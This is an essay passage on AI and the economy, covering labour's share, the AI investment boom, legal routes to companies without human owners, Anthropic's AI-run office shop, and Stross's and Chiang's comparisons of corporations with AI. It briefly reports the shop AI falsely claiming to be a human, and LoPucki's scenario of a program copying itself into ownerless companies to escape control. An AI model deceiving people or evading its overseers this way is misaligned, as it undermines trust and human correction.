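Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. In Restrepo's model, output eventually becomes the sum of what compute and labour contribute. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units and compute also contributes 100, so workers earn half. If compute grows to contribute 9,900 units, workers still earn 100, but that is now 1% of a total of 10,000. Even if they spend everything they earn, they can buy only a hundredth of what the economy produces. The owners of the compute would have to consume the rest themselves, give some of it away, or invest it in more compute.

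The "we" in Restrepo's title therefore refers to workers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), discussing the paper, summarise its answer as the claim that AGI can separate economic growth from human labour. That is different from separating growth from human wants. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo suggesting that compute may go to work critical for future progress, such as reducing existential risks, and that much of today's work may never be worth automating. An economy that uses its compute to keep people alive still has a human purpose, even if machines do the work.

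*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) models AGI as both labour and capital. It concludes that the value of additional human work may approach zero, so governments would need a universal basic income or a tax on AGI to sustain demand. That follows if households are the only buyers who matter. But if owners reinvest everything, as they do in von Neumann's model, demand can hold up while most people have nothing to spend. A basic income would still be an excellent idea because people need to eat, even if it weren't needed to sustain demand.

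*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies directly to Restrepo that people will be missed. It argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people check what machines have done. Without people to set goals, verify results and take responsibility for them, the economy could collapse into a "hollow" one. Alexander had a similar worry about small errors building up through a hundred layers of companies. The paper's argument gives people a strong reason to stay involved, but it's less clear that machines would have to stop without them, since a robot that makes steel for other robots can check whether the steel is good.

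### What the AI boom shows about demand

The current boom in AI investment is the closest thing to a real test of whether production can continue without human buyers. Large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. They buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, whose suppliers buy machinery from other companies. Much of this spending is investment, which counts as final demand, though households do hardly any of it. The boom fits Tugan-Baranovsky's idea of machines creating a market for machines.

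But the companies justify the spending by the customers they expect. They hope to sell subscriptions to the public, advertising to companies that want the public's attention, and software to businesses with their own customers. The boom shows that firms can buy from one another on a vast scale for years before most of those customers arrive, but not that they would do so if they expected none.

Some of the deals do look circular. Nvidia, for example, has invested in AI companies that buy its chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker gets the money back as revenue and its accounts look excellent, but in effect it has exchanged the chips for shares. Those shares will be worth something only if the developer finds people willing to pay for its products. Alexander's robot maker is in a better position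 because its customer pays in steel, which it can use immediately.

A data centre can't yet supply most of what goes into the next one. It can help to design chips and write software, and AI developers use much of their computing power to build better models. But the concrete, transformers and power stations come from companies that have to pay wages, and their workers buy food and rent homes. For production to continue without human buyers, AI and robots would have to do all of that work as well, and replace more equipment than they used up. Until then, the developers need money from investors, who keep asking when they will get it back.

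## Whether firms can end up with no human owners

Human investors who want their money back give today's companies one reason to serve people, and companies without human owners would lack it. Alexander didn't expect many such companies. In the Slate Star Codex essay, he reasoned that people must have paid for the first company. If that company invests in a second, and the second in a third, every chain of ownership still leads back to a person, so humans "should always be the stockholders of last resort". He was unsure of this argument, adding "is this right?" in brackets.

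Every chain of ownership began with a person, as the argument shows, but some large businesses no longer have anyone at the end of theirs. Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, put most of its stores under a Dutch foundation in 1982, and a Dutch foundation has no shareholders or members. In the United States, a nonprofit corporation can also do without members, and its directors then choose their own successors. These businesses have no human owners, but people still control them by sitting on their boards.

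### Dying out and buying out

A shareholder's death doesn't usually leave shares without an owner. In both America and Britain, if a shareholder dies without a will or any relatives, the shares go to the state.

A company could also buy out its owners. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern traces this idea to the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares and becomes "ownerless".

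It is hard for a company to end up with no human owners by buying back its own shares, because the purchases use up its value. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has a hundred shares. Each share it buys with its own cash costs $1 million and reduces the company's value by the same amount. After 99 purchases, one person owns all of a company worth $1 million, and a fair price for the last share would be everything the company has left.

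Borrowing avoids this problem. If the company earns $10 million a year and can borrow the full $100 million at 6%, it could repay the loan in about sixteen years, and after that nobody would own it. But if one shareholder kept a $1 million stake while the others sold, that shareholder would own the whole company once the loan was repaid, so every shareholder would want to be the one who didn't sell. A founder who wants a company without owners would do better to set it up without them from the start.

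### Programs with their own money

Banks want to know who their customers are, which makes it hard for a program to open an account. Bitcoin has no such requirement. Whoever holds a secret key can spend the coins, and a program can hold a key. In 2011 the programmer Gregory Maxwell described a file storage service that would support itself this way, charging customers in bitcoin. Bayern explains how such a program could pay for its own disk space and computing power and keep running without anybody's help.

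Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, extended the idea to cars in a talk in August 2013. He imagined a driverless taxi that owns itself. It would take fares in bitcoin, pay for its own fuel and repairs, and save up to buy another taxi. It could charge little more than its costs because it would have no owner taking a profit. If a city had too many of these taxis, some would run out of money and be scrapped.

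Hearn's taxi would still have to use public roads. The police can tow a car that has no registered keeper, however much money it holds, and the taxi could not sue for its return.

Low prices are the main economic argument for ownerless businesses. Bayern's example is a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and refill them. Suppose the machines cost $1 million and sell 400,000 snacks a year. An owner who wants an 8% return needs $80,000 a year, or 20 cents a snack, and a network with no owner could take that off the price. But somebody has to give it the first $1 million. Charities and cooperatives have long had a similar advantage without driving out shareholder-owned companies, partly because it's hard to raise money without promising a return.

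The DAO, the leaderless fund that Alexander mentioned, did promise one. It ran on Ethereum, a network that keeps a shared ledger as Bitcoin does but can also run programs. People sent in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that gave them votes and a share of the profits. By the time the token sale closed at the end of May 2016, around when Alexander published his essay, thousands of people had put in ether worth about $150 million.

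On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain The DAO. Its rules allowed members who disagreed with the majority to split off and take their share of the money, but the program paid out the share before it reduced the member's balance. The attacker wrote a program that requested another payout whenever a payment arrived, and so collected the same share repeatedly. About 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, went into a spin-off fund, where the rules blocked withdrawals for several weeks.

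During those weeks, Ethereum's developers wrote new software to reverse the theft. It moved the ether to an account from which investors could claim it back, and on 20 July most of the people running the network adopted it. A minority thought nobody should rewrite the ledger and carried on with the old version, which became Ethereum Classic. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, had argued that the ether was rightfully his because he had only used a feature of the program.

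So The DAO had thousands of owners, and when its program did something they hated, people outside the program overrode it. A program controls its money only as far as the people who run the network recording it allow. This may be less reassuring than it seems, because the Ethereum community has been reluctant to intervene again. When a user accidentally froze more than $150 million of other people's ether in November 2017, the community did not change the ledger to release it.

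Alexander's ride-hailing program, the one that would survive a ban on Uber, comes closer to having no owner. Its only link to one is the small profit it might send its author, and competition could end that. If anybody can copy the program, somebody can make a copy that sends the author nothing and charges slightly lower fares. Once the drivers and passengers have moved to the copy, the business would carry on without an owner, though the drivers would still own their cars.

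### Companies with no members

Unlike a program, a company can sign a lease or defend a lawsuit. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, therefore looked for a kind of company that a program could run with no person behind it. He chose the American limited liability company (LLC), which leaves most matters to a private contract between its owners, legally called members.

In his method, a founder sets up an LLC and writes a contract under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The founder, who is the company's only member, then transfers the program and its equipment to the company and resigns. The company can still own property, hire a lawyer and open a bank account.

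A company can lose all its members by accident. In Bayern's example, an LLC holds a family's property, and when the second parent dies the children have thirty days to decide whether to become members. The LLC has no members until one of them joins. A model law adopted by several states allows such gaps, and by default the company dissolves only after ninety consecutive days without members. Founders can change most of the model law's rules in their contract, and Bayern noticed that the ninety-day rule isn't on the list of rules they must keep. He concluded that an LLC could stay without members forever. Only one state would need to accept this, since other states generally leave a company's internal arrangements to the state that chartered it.

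Matthew Scherer (2018) took the opposite view in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer argued that an LLC is by definition an organisation of one or more persons, at least in New York, so it stops being an LLC when the last one leaves. He also argued that courts would find an LLC without members absurd. Bayern (2019) replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that New York law lets an LLC without members survive in some circumstances, and that Virginia law allows one to start without any.

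Bayern also asked how the question would reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who the owner is. It's hard to say what the neighbours have lost, or whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. Bayern is convincing about the neighbours, but a company with money in the bank and no owner would attract other plaintiffs, such as the founder's heirs and creditors, who would have good reason to argue that the founder never really left the company.

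In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, also doubted Bayern's reading of the LLC laws but accepted another of Bayern's methods. The founder sets up two companies, makes each a member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company then has an owner, as the law requires, but its only owner is the other company. The arrangement resembles one that worried Alexander, in which two companies were each other's only customers.

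LoPucki tested part of this himself. Bayern had thought that a corporation, unlike an LLC, must have human directors, so LoPucki registered a Delaware corporation whose charter gave it no board and put an LLC in charge. Delaware accepted the charter and the annual payment without asking for a director's name, and in August 2017 its website still showed the company in good standing. This shows what the registry accepted, but a judge might look harder. In *Algorithmic entities*, a newspaper article from April 2018, LoPucki (2018) wrote that legal scholars agreed anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation. That overstated the agreement, since Scherer still objected.

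Bayern saw few dangers in companies without human owners, because a program can already do most of what such a company could do with one willing human partner. LoPucki thought the missing human was the danger, because most people stop short of complete ruthlessness and the police can threaten them with prison. A program can also copy itself into new companies. LoPucki imagined a program that had copied itself into ten countries, each with a 90% chance of banning such companies. On average it would survive in one, but if the countries decided independently, there would still be about a 35% chance that all ten bans passed.

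LoPucki doubted that governments could find companies with no human owners. Researchers led by J.C. Sharman asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to set up companies anonymously. Almost half didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to require American companies to name the people behind them. Congress did pass such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

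Companies without human owners therefore look possible, though a court could decide otherwise. Few people have a reason to start one. LoPucki lists terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity, helping a favoured person or cause, and escaping blame for what the program does. The last may not work, because Bayern thinks a designer could still be liable for releasing a dangerous program. These motives are unlikely to move much of the economy out of human ownership unless the ownerless companies then grow faster than the rest.

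### A shop with an AI in charge

These arguments assume that software can run a business, which in 2016 it mostly couldn't. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and at what price. According to The Decoder, it could also search the web, take notes and talk to customers over Slack.

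Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them things far below cost, especially tungsten cubes, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to set goals and approve plans. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though The Decoder described the results as mixed.

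Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services, reports that the best models earned thousands of dollars on average, while a human earned $844. Some runs still went badly wrong as the record of past events grew long, and the simulated customers were presumably easier to deal with than Anthropic's staff. Models have improved greatly since Claude 3.7, so its losses are a poor guide to what software could do now.

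Claudius owned nothing, although its instructions, as quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, began, "You are the owner of a vending machine." In law a program is property and can't own other property, so the refrigerator and the takings must have belonged to one of the companies or to some other legal person. In Vending-Bench there was nothing real to own. Anthropic could also put a new boss over Claudius whenever it liked, as an owner could.

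Putting a program in charge of a company with no members would not be enough to escape that kind of control. Claudius would have stopped if Anthropic had stopped supplying Claude. An ownerless shop that rents its AI likewise depends on a company with owners. To be free of them, it would have to run its own copy of the AI on computers it could pay for. The legal obstacles may be easier to overcome. Reyes (2021) describes several American states that have already changed their business law to accommodate firms that run entirely on code.

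### Shareholders without a say

Owners can also lose control of a company without losing their shares in it. Bayern describes an LLC with a thousand members who hardly know each other, whose contract says that 990 of them must agree to any change. For a small fee, twenty of them promise in advance to vote no. At most 980 can then agree, so the program runs the company permanently, and the members are "powerless figureheads". In a post on an Oxford University law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether such a company differs from one with no members.

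If a company's members still get its profits, they can spend them on food and houses, so its earnings still end up serving people. People who expect to live off their shares in an automated economy are counting on this. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, answers a similar argument that AI will take over all work and give everybody equally good investment advice, so everybody's wealth will grow at the same rate and today's rich will stay richest for ever. Their wealth would grow without any effort from them, but they would have to trust whatever was managing it to keep paying them.

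Bayern's thousand members sign away their power all at once, but real shareholders are more likely to do it gradually. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means pointed out in 1932 that many large American companies had shares spread among so many owners that managers were effectively in charge. A shareholder who already leaves decisions to a chief executive gives up little more by leaving them to a program, and may well earn more.

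Owners are much more likely to lose control of their firms than to lose ownership. Giving up title means giving up the income, so few would do so on purpose, and the state or an heir will usually claim abandoned property. Owners expect to gain from letting software make the decisions, and those who refuse may lose money to rivals who accept. Critch's later story of automated companies is also about loss of control, and doesn't require the owners to disappear.

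Owners can keep control of a company when software makes its decisions. Anthropic's staff could see that Claudius was selling tungsten at a loss, and they knew enough about shops to tell that this was a mistake. Control would be harder to keep if no person could run the company any more. The owners might still have the votes to dismiss the software, but they would have to replace it with other software, and they would probably need a program to tell them whether the replacement was better.

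## Charles Stross on corporations as slow artificial intelligences

In his Leipzig talk, Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs", with a slow AI being an artificial agent that pursues its own goals at the speed of an organisation. He thinks people lost control of companies long ago, when humans still did every job inside them. Owners who can't judge the software running their company would have lost control of it in a new way.

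Stross claims that companies have goals that the people inside them needn't share, and that the history of companies therefore shows how AI is likely to behave. Evidence for the first claim isn't necessarily evidence for the second, since companies could have goals of their own and still be a poor guide to AI.

### Why he begins with religion

Stross used to write stories set ten years ahead by assuming that about 90% of that world already existed, another 9% would follow from known trends, and nobody could guess the last 1%. In a talk at the University of Edinburgh, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he dated the rule to around 2005. In Leipzig he put the proportions at 80%, 15% and 5%, and wanted a better way to predict the future.

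In his Leipzig talk, Stross, who wrote the singularity novel *Accelerando*, is skeptical of the idea that self-improving AI will soon transform everything. He calls transhumanism, the movement that looks forward to this, "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He says its story needs a miracle at several points, and he traces its ancestry to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov and his disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation. He also mentions Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, and says believers have reinvented original sin and Satan.

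This argument is weak, because an idea can have religious ancestors and still be true. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation is correct whatever his teacher believed. Stross's better argument is that he saw little sign of a humanlike, self-directed AI arriving soon, or of many people wanting one. He joked that an AI with a human mind would lie on the sofa and watch the Super Bowl. He expected tools that improve themselves in ways nobody understands, and that resemble a human mind about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. The software that ran Anthropic's shop less than eight years later was arguably not very humanlike, but it chose its own stock and prices.

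Stross keeps more of the singularity writers' work than his criticism of them suggests. The paperclip maximizer and instrumental convergence both come from people who worry about superintelligence. He can use both ideas without contradicting himself, because they describe how an agent with a goal behaves and don't depend on any miracle.

### The company as a hive

Stross says that people invented AI, by which he means corporations, between 1553 and 1844. He doesn't explain the first date, but he is probably thinking of the English merchants who pooled their money that year for the voyage that led to the Muscovy Company. In 1844 Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act let anybody register a company for a fee. Before that, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

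Stross then read out the 1790s lawyer Stewart Kyd's definition of a corporation as many individuals united into one body that outlives its members and can own property and sue. He asked the hackers in the audience whether this sounded like software. The definition describes an Oxford college at least as well. It shows that the law can treat a group as one person, but not that the group has a goal of its own.

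To argue that corporations have goals, Stross relies more on comparing them with animals. He describes companies as hives whose workers are as replaceable as the cells in a body. He says companies also eat one another, and thinks this is the main reason the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. Figures like these usually measure how long companies stay in the index, which they can leave without ceasing to exist.

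Stross's example of a boss who turned out to be replaceable is the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had dismissed him two months earlier. The company still went bankrupt the following March.

### What companies make and what they want

Stross takes his first examples from Elon Musk's own businesses. Tesla maximizes batteries, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. SpaceX maximizes the payload it puts into orbit, and SolarCity maximized solar panels. Although their products differ, all three companies need money, a need Stross compares to breathing.

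Stross's comparison with breathing doesn't show that companies are maximizers. People generally breathe only as much as they need to. A family brewery that covers its costs can spend a century making the beer its owners like. A company maximizes its revenue only if it would suffer for settling for enough, for example by losing customers to a cheaper rival or being sold by its shareholders to the highest bidder. Many companies face this pressure, especially large publicly traded ones.

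Stross also moves rather freely between revenue, profit and the return to shareholders. A shop that sold ten-dollar notes for nine dollars would have high revenue but lose money on every sale. Uber, by his account, gave up profit to grow, subsidising its drivers to put other taxi firms out of business. Later he lists several aims that a company has at once: its official purpose, profit, expansion, and whatever the person in charge wants. That describes companies more accurately, but it makes them less like a paperclip maximizer, which has a single goal.

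Stross's longest example is the car. He says the car industry alone isn't a pure paperclip maximizer, but he sees the outline of one when he adds oil, road building and accident insurance. In his telling, mass motoring needs petrol stations and pipelines, and the need for oil to supply them leads to an army in Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. At home, mass motoring leads to jaywalking laws and sprawling suburbs where buses and trams work badly.

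Stross's point is that none of the companies involved needs to want a war. But the more industries he adds, the harder it is to say what goal they share. Insurers, for instance, would like fewer crashes. Companies that profit from the same product often push in the same direction without a common aim. For a similar reason, Land's economy can seem to have growth as its goal.

### Alien invaders or greedy bosses

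Stross had made much the same complaint in a December 2010 blog post, without comparing companies to AI. He described them as hive organisms that seek growth and profit and avoid pain, by which he meant lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. The science fiction site Futurismic quoted his conclusion that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

Others connected companies with AI before Stross did. The University of Michigan computer scientist Kuipers (2012) thought there was very little risk of robots taking over the world, but argued that corporations were already intelligent agents whose rights and responsibilities society needed to define. Quiet Babylon published *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* in 2013. Jeremy Lent, who writes about the history of ideas, published "AI Has Already Taken Over. It's Called the Corporation" a few weeks before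 Stross's Leipzig talk.

Futurismic set Stross's post beside a simpler explanation by the economist Paul Krugman, who thought greedy individuals had caused the financial crisis by using companies to enrich themselves, often ruining the companies in the process, as at Lehman Brothers and AIG. If companies were hives, they would be remarkably bad at protecting themselves from their own members.

One commenter there thought that Krugman and Stross were both right. Bosses can loot a company because the people under them want to fit in and keep their jobs. This kind of conformity may be the best support for the claim that companies have goals of their own. Alexander, answering Chiang on Slate Star Codex, points out that everyone at Facebook knows offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. The company can behave this way even if nobody there is greedy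 or disagrees with the critics.

### Why the law falls behind

Stross thinks the law can sometimes restrain companies, and he uses car safety as an example. Brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra in the 1930s, seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars of the early 1970s had no crumple zones. He says today's cars have all three because the law requires them.

But an industry can capture its regulator, because regulators need to understand the industry and most people who understand a complex industry have worked in it. Stross's example is Ajit Pai, head of the American telecoms regulator and a former lawyer for the phone company Verizon. His agency had just voted to abolish net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Ernest Marples, the British transport minister who oversaw cuts to the railways in the 1960s, had a more direct interest,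 since he made a fortune from shares in a motorway builder.

Laws can also arrive too late. Websites in the European Union have to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that can track them. Stross thinks this requirement would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it came in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, estimated in 1995 that it was going through five years of change every year. At that rate, a delay of 15 to 18 years amounts to 75 to 90 years of change, which Stross calls nearly a century.

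The obvious way to deal with slow laws is to hire people who know the industry, but they are also the people most likely to go easy on it. This can happen even if companies don't have minds. Pai and Marples had careers and investments of their own, so Krugman could cite both as support for his view.

Stross also says that the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump were largely protests against democratic institutions that corporations had captured. He gives no evidence that voters saw it this way. His argument that laws come too late is much stronger, and is one of his best reasons for treating companies as a guide to AI. If the law can't keep up with an agent that takes years to act, it will probably do worse against one that takes seconds.

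### How the web learned to want attention

Stross's main example is the web, because companies pass their goals on to computers there. It had few advertisements in 1994, but businesses arrived in large numbers the next year, and the web needed funding. People assumed that charging a tiny sum for each page would cost too much to process, so websites sold banner advertisements instead, which Stross calls a terrible design decision.

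People have a limited number of hours in a week, so advertisers have to make better use of the time they get. Stross has a cat, and no number of advertisements for dog biscuits will make him buy any, so advertisers benefit from knowing who he is. Facebook collects information even about people without accounts, whose friends tag them in photographs. It also has to keep people looking, and people notice threats as readily as pleasant things. A program that selects whatever holds attention may therefore show them a public hanging in Iran instead of a couple kissing.

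Doctorow argued in a Boing Boing (2017) post about the talk that Stross had mistaken the cause. The web grew up just as American governments were removing Depression-era controls on finance, and investors had come to treat corporate growth as the greatest virtue. If websites had charged by the page, he argued, the same companies would have chased tiny payments as ruthlessly as they chased clicks. Stross added a note to his published text accepting most of this, but he called it a chicken-and-egg argument. He recalled that investors' money was hard to find in most places until late 1998 and that demand had started the boom.

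Doctorow's account fits Stross's theory better than Stross's own account does. If all companies pursue money whatever they make, how they chose to charge for web pages in 1995 shouldn't matter so much. It does matter somewhat, because readers notice a bill when they pay by the page but get none for free posts.

### From companies to their software

The economics site Equitable Growth, in its *Must-Read* on the talk, takes Stross to mean that corporations are a template for thinking about AI. The history of the web supports a slightly different and more plausible claim, that an AI reflects the business of the company that builds it. Facebook's software is designed to capture attention because Facebook sells attention, not because AIs in general resemble companies. As long as companies build most AI, it will be worth asking how they make their money.

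Stross ends with four kinds of AI that he expects to do more damage than companies have done: propaganda aimed at individual voters, fake video, addictive apps, and apps that organise violence. His most detailed example is a phone that recognises its owner's face and can detect where they are looking and whether they seem bored. An app could use this to learn which images hold their attention and generate stronger ones.

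The last example is the nastiest and the least consistent. A mobile game trains its players to work in teams and obey instructions, then one day rewards them for attacking people. Stross first says that the victims are whoever the developer hates, and then that the developer is just another paperclip maximizer, but hatred is a human motive that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't have.

Stross also gives examples of failures that one would not have predicted from the history of companies. Engineers who were mostly pale-skinned built a webcam that had trouble focusing on dark faces. Trolls taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to make racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within days. These failures came from the data and the people who supplied it, and they did not increase the companies' revenue.

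### How clever a company can be

Asked after the talk whether he meant that companies are literally AIs, Stross answered "Almost literally" and brought up the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering messages in Chinese, so well that people outside think somebody inside understands them. Searle used it to argue that a computer following rules doesn't understand anything either. Stross saw a company as such a room, full of people who turn inputs into outputs, and thought it made little difference if software did the same job.

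But the people in a company mostly do understand their part of the work. The company's intelligence comes from them, which limits how intelligent it can be. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky asks which tasks benefit from adding more people. Designing an airliner does, because thousands of engineers can work on different parts and together design a better plane than any of them could alone. Playing the board game Go mostly doesn't, and a company the size of Microsoft, playing in 2010, could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Garry Kasparov once beat a team of thousands of chess players who voted on their moves.

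Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing planes, so companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. Adding people doesn't make anyone think faster, and a company can't redesign its employees' brains. Alexander also rejected the comparison with superintelligence, in a post called "Things That Are Not Superintelligences". AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts it only in a limited sense. Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, minds that are better, and collections of many minds working together. Companies come closest to the third kind, but he calls such a collection superintelligent only if it is much more powerful than any human group so far.

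One reader of the AISafety.info article replied that well-organised human minds might together emulate a greater one. Brain cells do something like this, but they exchange signals in thousandths of a second, much faster than people in different departments can confer. A LessWrong essay, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, makes a better reply by counting an organisation's computers as part of it, since a company that does more of its thinking in software depends less on human brains. Stross, too, expects companies to go on automating. But then the company is becoming clever because its AI is clever, so the history of companies that ran on clerks and ledgers is less relevant to it.

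Stross can accept much of this, since he describes companies as slow, not as geniuses. A committee of ordinary people can pursue a goal that none of them likes. The objection is stronger against the claim that companies show how AI will behave. Arbital lists things a paperclip maximizer could do that a company can't, such as think far faster than people, make perfectly cooperative copies of itself and improve its own workings. It might turn a two-month lead over its nearest rival into one that nobody could close. Someone who had studied only companies would instead expect it to use corporate methods such as lobbying.

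### Customers, rivals and other institutions

Yudkowsky also doubts that companies pursue their goals single-mindedly. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Executives sometimes give up profit because they fear prison. If they had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit while they took the risk. Companies also have to deal with governments, the public and other companies, all made up of people who think just as fast. A commenter on Stross's talk on the website MetaFilter similarly argued that a company has to adapt to the outside world, while a paperclip maximizer ignores it. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths, but adds that they have done a lot of good by competing to provide things for people.

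Competition keeps a company from overcharging, but it also makes it expensive for the company to be kinder than its rivals. Customers are a better safeguard, but advertising weakens that safeguard because the people looking at the screen aren't the ones who pay. An advertiser may be quite satisfied with miserable users as long as they keep looking.

Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex that companies aren't special, since politics selects for whatever wins elections and evolution for whatever leaves offspring. A reader named Nornagest wrote that Stross's idea had seemed insightful until he noticed how much "motivated reasoning" it takes to single out corporations. Another reader thought that systems that rely more on state force were almost certainly worse. Stross partly agrees about governments, but says they resemble companies because they have come to imitate them.

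Even so, another reader gave a good reason to single out companies. They are the most likely to build powerful AI, and they put money first. A church might pursue its goals just as blindly, but it doesn't run recommendation software.

Speaking about AI in Stuttgart in November 2023, shortly after the British government's AI safety summit, Stross argued against relying on ideas from twentieth-century science fiction, according to *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023). This doesn't answer Yudkowsky because, as with Stross's remarks about religion, the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it's true. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, counts the Leipzig talk among the few pieces of writing that made him rethink a subject.

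### Companies that can't do without us

The Leipzig talk ends with a paperclip maximizer at work and the remark that "you are the paper". People are the raw material in this image, so the manufacturer still needs them. The phone that watches its owner's face depends on the owner continuing to look at it, and the advertiser pays because the owner may buy something. The battery company that Alexander describes on Slate Star Codex can keep going after it loses its last human customer, but an advertising company without people would have nothing left to sell.

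Stross's corporations pursue goals that people don't share, and they do it by holding on to people. His account of children's videos on YouTube comes closest to describing machines that deal only with one another. Automated channels copy popular videos, add their own keywords and advertisements, and re-upload them to climb the search rankings. One program makes the video and another ranks it. But a small child still has to watch it, and an advertiser has to believe that the child's parents will buy the advertised toy.

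## Ted Chiang on feared AI as a portrait of capitalism

BuzzFeed News published Ted Chiang's "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear" nine days before Stross spoke in Leipzig. Stross used companies to predict how AI would behave, while Chiang was more interested in why the people who run companies fear it so much.

Chiang begins with Elon Musk, who had told a meeting of American state governors that summer that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Musk had also given *Vanity Fair* the example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to pick more. Eventually, without any hostility to people, it concludes that the best way to maximise its output is to destroy civilisation and cover the whole Earth in strawberry fields.

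Most people find this absurd, Chiang writes, so he wonders why a surprising number of technologists don't.

### Two arguments in one essay

Chiang gives one argument about companies and another about AI, and readers have disagreed about which he meant. The argument about companies goes roughly like this:

1. The strawberry AI is frightening because it pursues one goal without limit, never asks whether the goal is worth it, and has nobody to stop it.
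2. Silicon Valley companies try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly.
3. The people in charge could question this, but capitalism doesn't reward them for doing so.
4. Governments could restrain the companies from outside, but they have left the internet almost entirely unregulated.
5. So these companies are already dangerous, for the same reasons as the strawberry AI.

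The argument about AI is different:

1. Nobody has a clear idea of what a superintelligence would be. It might as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician proving theorems that no human can follow.
2. Technologists nevertheless imagine one that behaves like a ruthless startup.
3. They imagine it because they have behaved that way themselves.
4. A machine that really was superintelligent ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest, including its own.
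5. So the fear is a projection, and no evidence of a real threat.

Chiang sums up his argument by saying that Silicon Valley's capitalists have made "a devil in their own image". He concludes that the billionaires who warn about AI are sincere. He rejects the more cynical explanation, that Google and Facebook encourage the fear to distract people from what they do with users' data. If that were true, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but he was fairly relaxed about AI.

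Neither argument depends on the other's conclusion. Companies could be as greedy as Chiang says whether AI turned out to be harmless or lethal.

### Whether companies behave like the strawberry AI

Most of Chiang's examples are of recklessness. Facebook changed its motto from "Move fast and break things" to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", which Chiang takes to mean that it wanted to preserve what it had built, whatever happened to everybody else's work. When Uber needed more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang jokes that an AI looking for investors would describe its strawberry fields as a long overdue disruption of land use policy.

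The economist Joshua Gans replied the next day in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017). He admired Chiang's stories but thought the essay was an incoherent mess. Chiang had written that Google, Facebook and Amazon escape antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. Gans thought they plainly were monopolies in some markets, and that the resulting scrutiny forced them to hold back. The European Commission had fined Google €2.4 billion that June for favouring its own shopping service, and in August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Chiang was wrong that the companies escaped scrutiny, but a ruling nearly seven years after his essay doesn't suggest that the scrutiny held Google back much.

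Chiang and Gans also disagreed about advertising. Chiang asked why Facebook didn't sell a version without advertisements, and answered that its real goal was to show them. Gans thought users wouldn't pay more than the advertisements earned. Facebook's parent company started selling such a version in Europe in November 2023, after courts and regulators there had restricted its use of personal data. Gans's explanation may well be right for the earlier years, but it hardly contradicts Chiang's. A company that shows advertisements because that pays best, and offers an alternative under legal pressure, is much like the one Chiang describes.

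Under Alexander's reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, a reader called Conrad Honcho raised the better objection that a company, unlike the AI, stops making paperclips when nobody will pay for more. A strawberry company would likewise stop long before its fields covered the Earth. A good field yields perhaps 50 tonnes a hectare a year, so the Earth's 15 billion hectares of land would produce around 250 kilograms a day for every person alive.

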